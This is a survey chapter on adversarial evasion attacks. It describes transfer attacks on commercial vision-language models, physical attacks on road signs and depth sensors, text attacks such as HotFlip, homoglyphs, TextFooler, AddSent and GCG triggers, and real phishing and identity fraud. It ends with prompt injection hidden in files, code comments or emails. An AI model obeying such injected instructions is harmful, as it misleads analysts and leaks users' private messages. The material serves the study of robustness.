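Hiding the scores therefore made this attack much more expensive without preventing it. It does nothing against transfer, which uses no scores.

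### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text. It has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker chooses a target image and tries to alter another image so that the model describes it as if it showed the target. Most of these models first use a network called an encoder to turn the image into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. Attackers use public encoders as surrogates, often versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

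Early transfer attacks of this kind mostly failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the failed changes looked like nearly uniform noise, and that models often called the images "blurry" or "abstract". Their own attack, M-Attack, repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop from the altered image, covering at least half of it, and enlarge the crop to full size.
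2. Compute its embedding with three CLIP models, and measure how similar each embedding is to that of the target image or a crop of it.
3. Change each pixel by one brightness step in the direction that raises the average similarity, staying within 16 steps of the original.

The cropping forces each part of the image to carry recognisable details of the target. Matching whole images instead gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer, because the change fitted the surrogates too closely. Using a single surrogate cut the success rate by about 40 per cent.

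To measure success, the team had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 images, the attack had a 95 per cent success rate against GPT-4o. This is a loose test, and the results were weaker when the team compared GPT-4o's descriptions with keywords they had listed by hand for each target. The descriptions matched at least half of the keywords for 54 per cent of the images and all of them for 13 per cent. With a budget of 4 brightness steps instead of 16, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95 to 26 per cent. A change of 16 steps may also be visible to a person.

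In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and stricter test on newer models. They used 1,000 pairs of images, kept the budget of 16 steps, and asked each model to describe the image in no more than 25 words. They required a similarity of at least 0.5, as rated by GPT-4o. They tested M-Attack and a new attack of their own, both built on the same five surrogates.

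| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 2025, similarity above 0.3 | 94–95% (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1) | 78–81% (Gemini 2.0 models) | 29–37% (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models) |
| M-Attack, 2026, at least 0.5 | 22–29% (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5) | 31% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash) | 43–54% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8) |
| New attack, same models and threshold | 67–70% | 78–79% | 74–82% |
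| New attack, August 2026, at least 0.5 | 56–61% (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, Sol) | 81% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 76% (Claude Opus 5) |

The second test was stricter than the first, so the drop between the first two rows does not show that OpenAI's and Google's models became harder to fool. Much of M-Attack's failure on the 2026 models came from the attack itself, since the better attack in the third row succeeded on most images under the same conditions, without querying the models while building the images.

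The new attack compares images in more detail. It sorts the features of small image patches into ten groups and matches groups in the altered image with similar groups in the target, giving less weight to groups without a good match. It also averages the gradient over five copies of the image, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original and random colour shifts. In a smaller test on six commercial models, leaving out the brightness and colour changes lowered the average success rate from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent.

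These tests measure whether the model describes the target's subject, which is a weaker result than making it return an exact sentence. For example, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested attack images on the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In one case all three described a panda as a dog, and in another a pizza was described as a scene with elephants. A picture of a bird, altered so that the models would describe scissors, only shifted the descriptions towards "metallic or scissor-like features".

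Attackers may be able to compute a single perturbation, called a universal perturbation, and reuse it across many images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) extends universal perturbations to targeted attacks on commercial models and reports strong transfer.

### Expectation over transformation

In a printed attack, the attacker controls the object but not the camera, so the angle, distance and lighting change from one picture to the next. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves slightly.

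Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for a change that works on average across many views:

minimise the average of L(T(x + δ), t) over random transformations T.

Each T simulates one view by rotating, resizing, brightening or darkening the object. At every step, the attacker draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient through each, and averages the results. Suppose one point on a sticker has a gradient of 0.9 from straight ahead, −0.5 from the left and −0.6 from the right. Based on the front view alone, the attacker would darken that point to lower the loss. But the average over all three views is about −0.07, so the attacker brightens it. Athalye's team used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

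Physical attacks had begun a little earlier, in 2016, when Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else. They changed only the pixels covered by the frames and optimised one pattern over several photographs of the wearer. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

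In 2017 Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be faint. Their adversarial patch, a brightly coloured sticker, could use any colours but covered only a small area. Placed next to a banana, it made a classifier label the image "toaster". They had optimised the patch over many backgrounds, positions and sizes, so an attacker could print it without knowing what scene it would appear in.

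Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames recorded from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and knew its weights. The classifier did not control the car.

### Road signs and production cars

Results like these have only partly carried over to production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 against patches meant to hide a sign. They recreated three published attacks, including the one from Eykholt's group, and built each on two surrogate detectors. They tried these attacks on the stop signs and speed-limit signs that each car could recognise, for a total of 30 tests. Each test consisted of three runs at up to 5 miles per hour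 on a rooftop car park.

In 28 of the 30 tests, the car recognised the sign every time. The attacks in the other two tests worked in all three runs, but both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests.

One possible reason is that three of the four cars remembered signs. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then removed it for a minute, these cars still displayed it when they reached the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once. If there are ten such moments and a hiding attack has an independent 80 per cent chance at each, it hides the sign throughout only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent of the time.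 An attack that creates a false sign, with an independent 20 per cent chance at each moment, succeeds 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent of the time.

But memory cannot explain every failed attack, because the car without it recognised the stop sign in every test. Two attacks also fooled a car that had memory. The production systems probably also differed too much from the surrogates for most patches to transfer.

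Fake signs have done better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a detector identifies as a road sign. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97 per cent of the runs. Among 121 people shown such pictures and others, 21 per cent thought the team's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs.

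Both teams judged success by what appeared on the car's displays, so neither showed a production car braking or running a stop sign because of an attack. Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether attacks change how a car drives, and a fake stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. Signs from earlier attacks never stopped the car, because it recognised them only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

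### Patterns that change a distance

Some recent attacks on vehicles leave the label alone and corrupt an estimate of distance. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The distance to that point is

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift between the pictures.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 metres apart, a point that shifts 50 pixels between the two images is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 60 or 40 pixels, which would put the object at 8.3 or 12.5 metres.

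The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described experiments by Sara Rampazzi's team with two universities in Japan. Stripes and similar repeated patterns caused this mistake in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. Ordinary fences can also cause it, without any attacker.

A small patch is not always enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern, placed 7 metres away, still gave a nearly correct estimate of 7.1 metres, so the attack needed a more carefully structured pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole car with an optimised texture to make it blend into the background of the depth estimate. The effect appeared in photographs taken with two phones, and in the Apollo driving software the texture increased missed detections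 and path-planning failures.

The Florida team's test came closer to testing a complete vehicle. At a controlled site, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. This made an autonomous vehicle's perception system estimate that part of the car was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The university's announcement gives no success rate, and a projected pattern is easier to control at a test site than on a public road.

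## Changing a text's label

An attacker cannot change a word slightly in the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. Text reaches a model as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters), and the attacker can only replace, add or delete whole tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a gradient step that moved the list for "good" slightly towards that of another word would produce a list that matches no word.

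Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts never look quite identical, although two different images may. Even a small change to a text may alter its correct label. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film", a classifier that switches from positive to negative has made no mistake. A limit on only the number of changed words would allow this, so attacks on text need other limits too.

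Morris and colleagues sort the limits on how an attack may change a text into four kinds. They show how each can be broken by altering the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Limit | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Correct grammar | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Few characters changed | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
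| No sign of tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

Not every attacker needs all four. A plagiarist trying to get past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone who uploads a pirated book doesn't need to hide the changes, because the people who download it know about them and don't care.

### Changing single characters

A typo usually leaves the meaning clear to a person. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. One story described the "mood of optimism" in Soweto on the township's 100th birthday. The network labelled it "World" with 57 per cent confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95 per cent confidence.

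HotFlip finds such changes with gradients, even though it cannot take a gradient step. The network represents each token by an embedding that it learned in training. Let e_a be the embedding of the present token a, e_b that of a possible replacement b, and ∇L the gradient of the loss for the numbers at that position. Replacing a by b changes the loss by about

(e_b − e_a) · ∇L.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, e_a is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). A replacement with the embedding (0.6, −0.1) differs from a by (0.4, −0.6), so it should raise the loss by 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. A replacement with the embedding (0.1, 0.9) should lower it by 0.35. An untargeted attacker would choose the first replacement.

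A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single replacements, and testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the network. HotFlip uses the estimate to rank them after one forward and one backward pass. The ranking is rough because the estimate is most accurate for small changes, and replacing a character is a large one, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each replacement, as PGD does after each step. It also keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts at each stage instead of only one.

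The attack could change up to 10 per cent of a story's characters. It fooled the network on more than 90 per cent of the stories, even when success required 90 per cent confidence in the wrong label. People identified the topics of the altered stories almost as accurately as those of the originals, with median accuracies of 85.7 and 87.5 per cent. The network was so sensitive because one wrong character could make its representation of a word resemble that of a different word. It placed "llps", an altered "Alps", closest to "lips", and "pas!t" closest to "pasturing".

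The same estimate works for tokens of any size, and many later attacks have used it, including attacks on the search components of systems that answer questions from documents.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some changes to characters leave nothing for a reader to notice. Unicode, the standard that gives every character in every script a number, contains many characters that look the same. The Latin "a" has the number U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" has U+0430. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes this kind of substitution and two others:

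- **Look-alikes** (homoglyphs) replace a letter with a character of the same or nearly the same shape.
- **Invisible characters**, such as U+200C, sit between two letters and show nothing on the screen.
- **Reordering characters**, such as U+202E, make the screen show the text that follows from right to left. An attacker can store "doog" and have the reader see "good".

These changes exploit the step that divides a text into tokens. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that a model's vocabulary does not contain the unusual characters, so a word with one of them becomes an "unknown" token or breaks into the wrong pieces. Misspelling "free" hid that word from the toy spam filter, and replacing an "e" with a Cyrillic "е" would do the same without a visible misspelling.

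*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports an early test of look-alikes, in which the performance of leading models fell by up to 82 per cent, depending on the task, while people were affected mildly or not at all. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues extended the attack to the other kinds of character. Three such insertions were enough to break most models, and the attack also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need to clean their input, as other software does. A later section examines this defence and spelling correction.

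The weakness persists in some current classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector recognised every unaltered sample. Replacing 5 per cent of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, let 13 per cent of the samples through, and replacing 20 per cent let 41 per cent through. Replacing more characters let no more samples through, so the detector still caught more than half of them.

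Chatbots can often recover the original from such text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) searched for look-alike characters that would make problems unreadable to chatbots but not to people. The most popular chatbots read many of these characters as the originals, so the researchers asked the chatbots about each candidate and kept those the chatbots failed to recognise, including an unusual form of the digit 7.

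### Replacing words with TextFooler

Typos may look suspicious, and a spelling checker can correct them. Replacing words with synonyms avoids misspellings. The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights.

```
inputs: text x, correct label y, minimum similarity ε

for each word w in x:
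    importance of w ← how far the score for y falls
                      when w is deleted
remove common words such as "the" and "when"
sort the other words by importance, highest first

for each word w in that order:
    C ← the 50 nearest words to w, by embedding,
        with a similarity above 0.7
    drop from C any word that is not the same part of speech
    drop any word that takes the text's similarity below ε
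    if a word in C changes the label:
        use the one that keeps the text most similar to x
        return the altered text
    if a word in C lowers the score for y:
        substitute the one that lowers it most
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Here ε is a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance. TextFooler measures similarity by using a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn each version of the text into a vector, then comparing the directions of the two vectors. If deleting a word changes the label, the word's importance score also includes the rise in the new label's score.

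One of the reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. (The sentences in this example are real, but the probabilities, the rejected candidates and the order of the steps are illustrative.) Deleting "contrived" lowers the probability to 0.62, deleting "totally" to 0.80, and deleting "situations" to 0.87. TextFooler therefore starts with "contrived". It drops "ploy" from the word's list of neighbours because "ploy" is a noun, and it chooses "engineered" over "fabricated" because "engineered" lowers the probability more.

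| Word | Replacement | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| (original review) | | 0.95 |
| "contrived" | "engineered" | 0.70 |
| "totally" | "fully" | 0.56 |
| "situations" | "circumstances" | 0.41 (now "positive") |

The altered review reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." A person still sees it as negative, although "engineered" is a milder criticism than "contrived".

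TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 86.0 per cent to 11.5 per cent on short film reviews. The attack changed about one word in six and took 166 queries per review. On reviews ten times as long, it changed only 6.1 per cent of the words but took 1,134 queries per review. Most of the drop in accuracy on the short reviews came from choosing the right words to change. When the attack changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent.

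The altered texts transferred less well. Two other models still correctly labelled 75 to 90 per cent of the long film reviews that had fooled one model. An attacker who could not see the real classifier's scores would therefore have succeeded much less often.

Newer methods mostly change how the attacker finds candidates. BERT-Attack hides a word and uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), still treats both methods as standard points of comparison, but criticizes them for drawing on general lists of candidates instead of learning a particular model's weaknesses.

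### Whether the meaning survives

The main objection to these results is that many of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing or are no longer proper English. Morris and colleagues collected examples from TextFooler, which had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a success because the label changed from positive to negative. TextFooler also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

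Jin and colleagues had also checked their examples with people, with a much more favourable result. Their judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92 per cent of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues think that asking about similarity was too easy a test, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler scored 3.28. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an earlier attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to alter texts and scored 2.70.

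A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered reviews could tell them apart 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its limits. They used human ratings to help choose higher minimum similarities, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The average meaning score rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The table gives the attack success rate against BERT. In the last two datasets, the model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

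| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the fall in the success rate. Without it, the rate on short film reviews rose back to 52.9 per cent, while removing the grammar checker raised it by only one point. A better search, the genetic algorithm, did not help much. It reached 12.0 per cent under the same limits and used about 160 times as many queries. HotFlip reported the same problem in 2017. Its method, when applied to whole words and limited to close synonyms, found adversarial examples for just 2 per cent of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

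TextFooler's headline figures therefore greatly overstate how often swapping synonyms alone can fool a classifier. But a success rate of 10 per cent can be enough for a spammer, who needs only one message to get through. If each message independently had a 10.6 per cent chance of having a valid altered version, a spammer who drafted 20 messages would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. Some attackers also do not need to preserve the exact meaning. "Gargantuan character interaction" is odd, but most readers would still take it as praise, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong.

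Papers still report high success rates. *SEP-Attack* (2026), a word-level attack that relies on transfer, reports 97.9 per cent on IMDB reviews against SHIELD, a defended version of BERT. This figure can be compared with the 5 to 15 per cent in the table only if the attack worked under equally strict limits on changes in meaning.

### Adding a distracting sentence

An attacker can avoid much of this dispute by leaving the original words alone and adding new ones. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this to models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model correctly chose John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model chose Jeff Dean.

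Their method, AddSent, builds the extra sentence from the question:

1. Change the important words, so that the new sentence cannot answer the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
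4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Then try the remaining versions, up to five, and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang measured accuracy with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Their attack lowered the average across 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. A cruder version, AddAny, added ten words in any order. It searched common words and words from the question for the most harmful combination. AddAny lowered the average of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but it could take thousands of queries per question and needed access to the models' probabilities.

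People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent. Jia and Liang attribute most of this to chance, because AddSent takes the worst result from several attempts and people make occasional mistakes anyway. People scored 89.2 with one randomly chosen sentence.

These models failed because they did not react to changes that mattered, such as "Champ Bowl" for "Super Bowl", and accepted a sentence because it shared words with the question. Jia and Liang call this overstability, in contrast to the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which react to changes that don't matter. Later researchers made the distracting sentences longer and more varied, as *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) recounts. A new edition of the dataset also included questions that the paragraph does not answer.

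### Universal triggers

AddSent writes a new sentence for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a trigger, a few tokens that work on any input, as a universal perturbation does for images. Their search starts by putting a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch, uses HotFlip's estimate to find better tokens for each position, and repeats until the trigger stops improving.

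The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for a classifier of film reviews. Adding those three words to positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The team had barred words that express an opinion, such as "awful". A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13 per cent.

In SNLI sentence pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, putting "nobody" before the second sentence reduced accuracy from about 90 per cent to below 1 per cent. This held for three models, including one the team had not used in the search. Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to biases in SNLI, where certain words occur so often with one label that a model can use them as a shortcut. The example is less clear-cut than the film reviews, since a person might also read "nobody" as denying the sentence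 after it.

Anyone can copy a trigger and use it without access to a model, but strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that looked more natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims to replace ungrammatical triggers, which simple checks can detect, with sensible phrases.

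### Rewriting the whole text

A paraphrase can change every word in a sentence and the order of the words. It would fail any test based on the number of changed characters, yet it may preserve the meaning better than a series of separate substitutions. In 2018 researchers generated paraphrases with machine-translation systems. Jia and Liang had avoided this approach a year earlier because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and programs could not yet paraphrase precisely enough.

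Language models have made it much easier to change the label a model gives a text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses them to rewrite texts so that other language models misclassify them. Earlier automatic attacks applied fixed recipes, such as inserting typos or paraphrasing blindly, whereas these attacks adapt the text to the target. The rewritten texts also fooled models not used in the attack. According to the paper, such attacks are likely to become more effective as language models improve, since attackers benefit from the same progress as defenders.

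### Larger language models as classifiers

A language model can classify text without special training if the user describes the labels in the prompt. Ordinary typos make some of these models less accurate. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wanted. Random typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.3 percentage points, that of Llama-3.1-8B by 6.9 and that of a DeepSeek model of similar size by 25.9. Qwen2-7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost 11.7 points. The test used one random set of typos on 500 requests, so small differences between models mean little. An attacker who chose typos to cause errors could do more damage with the same number.

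Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied deliberate attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, and trained them further on 20,000 examples of each task. The tasks included recognising spam, judging film reviews, and deciding which of two chatbot answers was more harmless.

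Each attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The strongest, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), added ten tokens. Like HotFlip, it uses the gradient to list promising token replacements, then runs the model on them and keeps the best. The team checked a sample by hand to confirm that the additions had not changed the correct label.

Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, although all the Pythia models classified at least 98 per cent of ordinary messages correctly. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

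The success rate rose smoothly at every model size as attackers used more computation to run GCG for longer. Attacking a larger model always took more computation in absolute terms, because each trial requires running the model.

The defenders' main use of computation was adversarial training, in which the team repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of resistance.

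Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On spam, the attacker had the advantage at every model size tested, because doubling the defender's computation always less than doubled the attacker's. If, for illustration, the attacker's computation grew as the defender's to the power 0.7, a defender who used 16 times as much would force the attacker to use only 16^0.7 ≈ 7 times as much.

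The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and from attacks similar to those used in training. When the attacker moved the tokens from the end of the message to the beginning, no model kept much of its resistance. Larger models kept most of theirs when the attacker put the tokens nine-tenths of the way through.

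### When the output is not a label

Howe and colleagues studied mainly classifiers because an attack on one has clearly succeeded when it turns a correct label into a wrong one. There is no such test for a language model that writes free text. The experiments on commercial vision-language models had the same difficulty, since their success rates depended on how similar two descriptions had to be to count as a match.

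Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this makes research on attacks harder. Many attacks now aim to make a model produce "harmful" text, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often have another language model decide whether text is harmful. That model may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

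The limits on the attacker are also unclear. An image attack must stay within, say, 8/255 of a particular photograph, because turning a cat into a dog and getting the label "dog" proves nothing. Harmful text is unwelcome whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually allow any prompt at all. But some prompts, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplies, reveal no real weakness. (Prompts and documents can also contain instructions for the model to obey, which raises separate problems.)

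The search is difficult even with a clear goal. Gradients are less useful for text than for images, and Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automatic methods do. A defence that stops an automatic attack may therefore fail against a person. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat a test.

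Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones. For research that aims at scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with precise rules, like those that L∞ budgets set for images. Changing a text's spam label by adding ten tokens is one such problem.

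## What real attackers have done

The researchers in the previous sections chose which model to attack and decided what counted as success. Criminals have less control, and their recorded attacks mostly use simpler methods. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no evidence that adversarial examples or gradient computations had caused any real incident. They then examined data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages.

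### Phishing pages with uncertain scores

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords or card numbers. One kind of detector compares a screenshot of each page with the genuine pages of well-known brands. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial system does this:

1. If the page is identical to a known genuine page, the system passes it.
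2. Otherwise, neural networks score how closely the page resembles each brand's pages. If the highest score is above an upper threshold, the system treats the page as an imitation and flags it.
3. If the highest score is below a lower threshold, the system assumes that the page belongs to some unrelated site and passes it.
4. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the page joins a queue for a human analyst.

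A phisher therefore wants a page that looks enough like the brand to deceive a person but not enough to reach the upper threshold.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages from July 2022 on which their company's detector was uncertain. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. According to the NIST taxonomy, the team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages, though the team's own slides put the number of uncertain pages that month at about 9,000. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, not optimisation. The 100 pages do not show how common such attacks were, because the team looked closely at only a small part of the uncertain pages.

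Two researchers sorted the 100 pages by apparent tactic, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints their counts. The company's name was in an unusual style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 pages used cropping. Another 13 had no logo, 11 had a stretched one, and three used masking. The full list adds up to 147, so some pages used more than one tactic. These labels are guesses about intent, since a blurry logo may be an attempt at evasion or may just be a copy of a small image. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) also found that phishers manipulate logos, along with pop-ups and login forms.

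A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people and told them that the study was about phishing. Participants recognised 51 per cent of ordinary phishing pages and 63 per cent of the real evasive ones. The evasive pages may have been less convincing, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018 and covered 15 brands, while the evasive ones covered eight.

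The team also made evasive pages, all of which got past a detector it had trained. People spotted 85 per cent of the pages with added typos, but only 50 to 56 per cent of those with small images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background, about the same as for ordinary phishing pages. A phisher can therefore evade some detectors without making the page more suspicious to people. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing. Some of the real evasive pages fooled almost all of them, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others.

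### Masks, wigs and deepfakes

In the second half of 2020, several US states used ID.me, an online identity-checking service, to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. NIST reports that the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool these checks. People wore masks, showed images or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes (artificially generated likenesses). In a document for state governments, ID.me shows some of the masks and presents each as an identity theft that its selfie check prevented. The 80,000 figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded.

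In 2022, US federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had successfully used various wigs to verify fake driver's licences through ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Some of these attempts differ from the patterned eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues printed to make a network misidentify the wearer. If a fraudster holds up a photograph of another person, the network may match the face correctly, but the system wrongly accepts the photograph as proof that the person pictured is in front of the camera. NIST counts both as evasion because the attacker changes only what the system receives.

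### Demonstrations by researchers

NIST separates these frauds from attacks by researchers to expose weaknesses in commercial products. One was a universal evasion attack on a malware detector from the security company Cylance. In another, researchers trained a surrogate of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to attack the real one. Palo Alto Networks, also a security company, reported attacks on two more detectors, one for traffic between malware and the people controlling it and one for internet addresses generated by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

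These demonstrations resemble the research more closely than the frauds do. They show that surrogates and universal attacks can work on commercial products, but NIST says none of the demonstrations led to attacks in the wild.

### Prompt injection as evasion

When an analyst asks a language model whether a file is malicious, the model receives both the question and the file's contents as text. A sentence in the file that looks like an instruction may therefore affect the model as if the analyst had written it. This is called prompt injection, and it is also an evasion attack if it makes the model return the wrong label.

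Padding spam and swapping synonyms both depend on how a particular model reacts to particular words. An injected instruction works through its ordinary meaning, so an attacker can write one without gradients, a surrogate or any queries. The instruction also need not interfere with the rest of the file. In a program, for example, the attacker can put it in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code.

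Prompt injection has uses beyond evasion. For example, an instruction in an email might make an AI assistant forward private messages without mislabeling anything.

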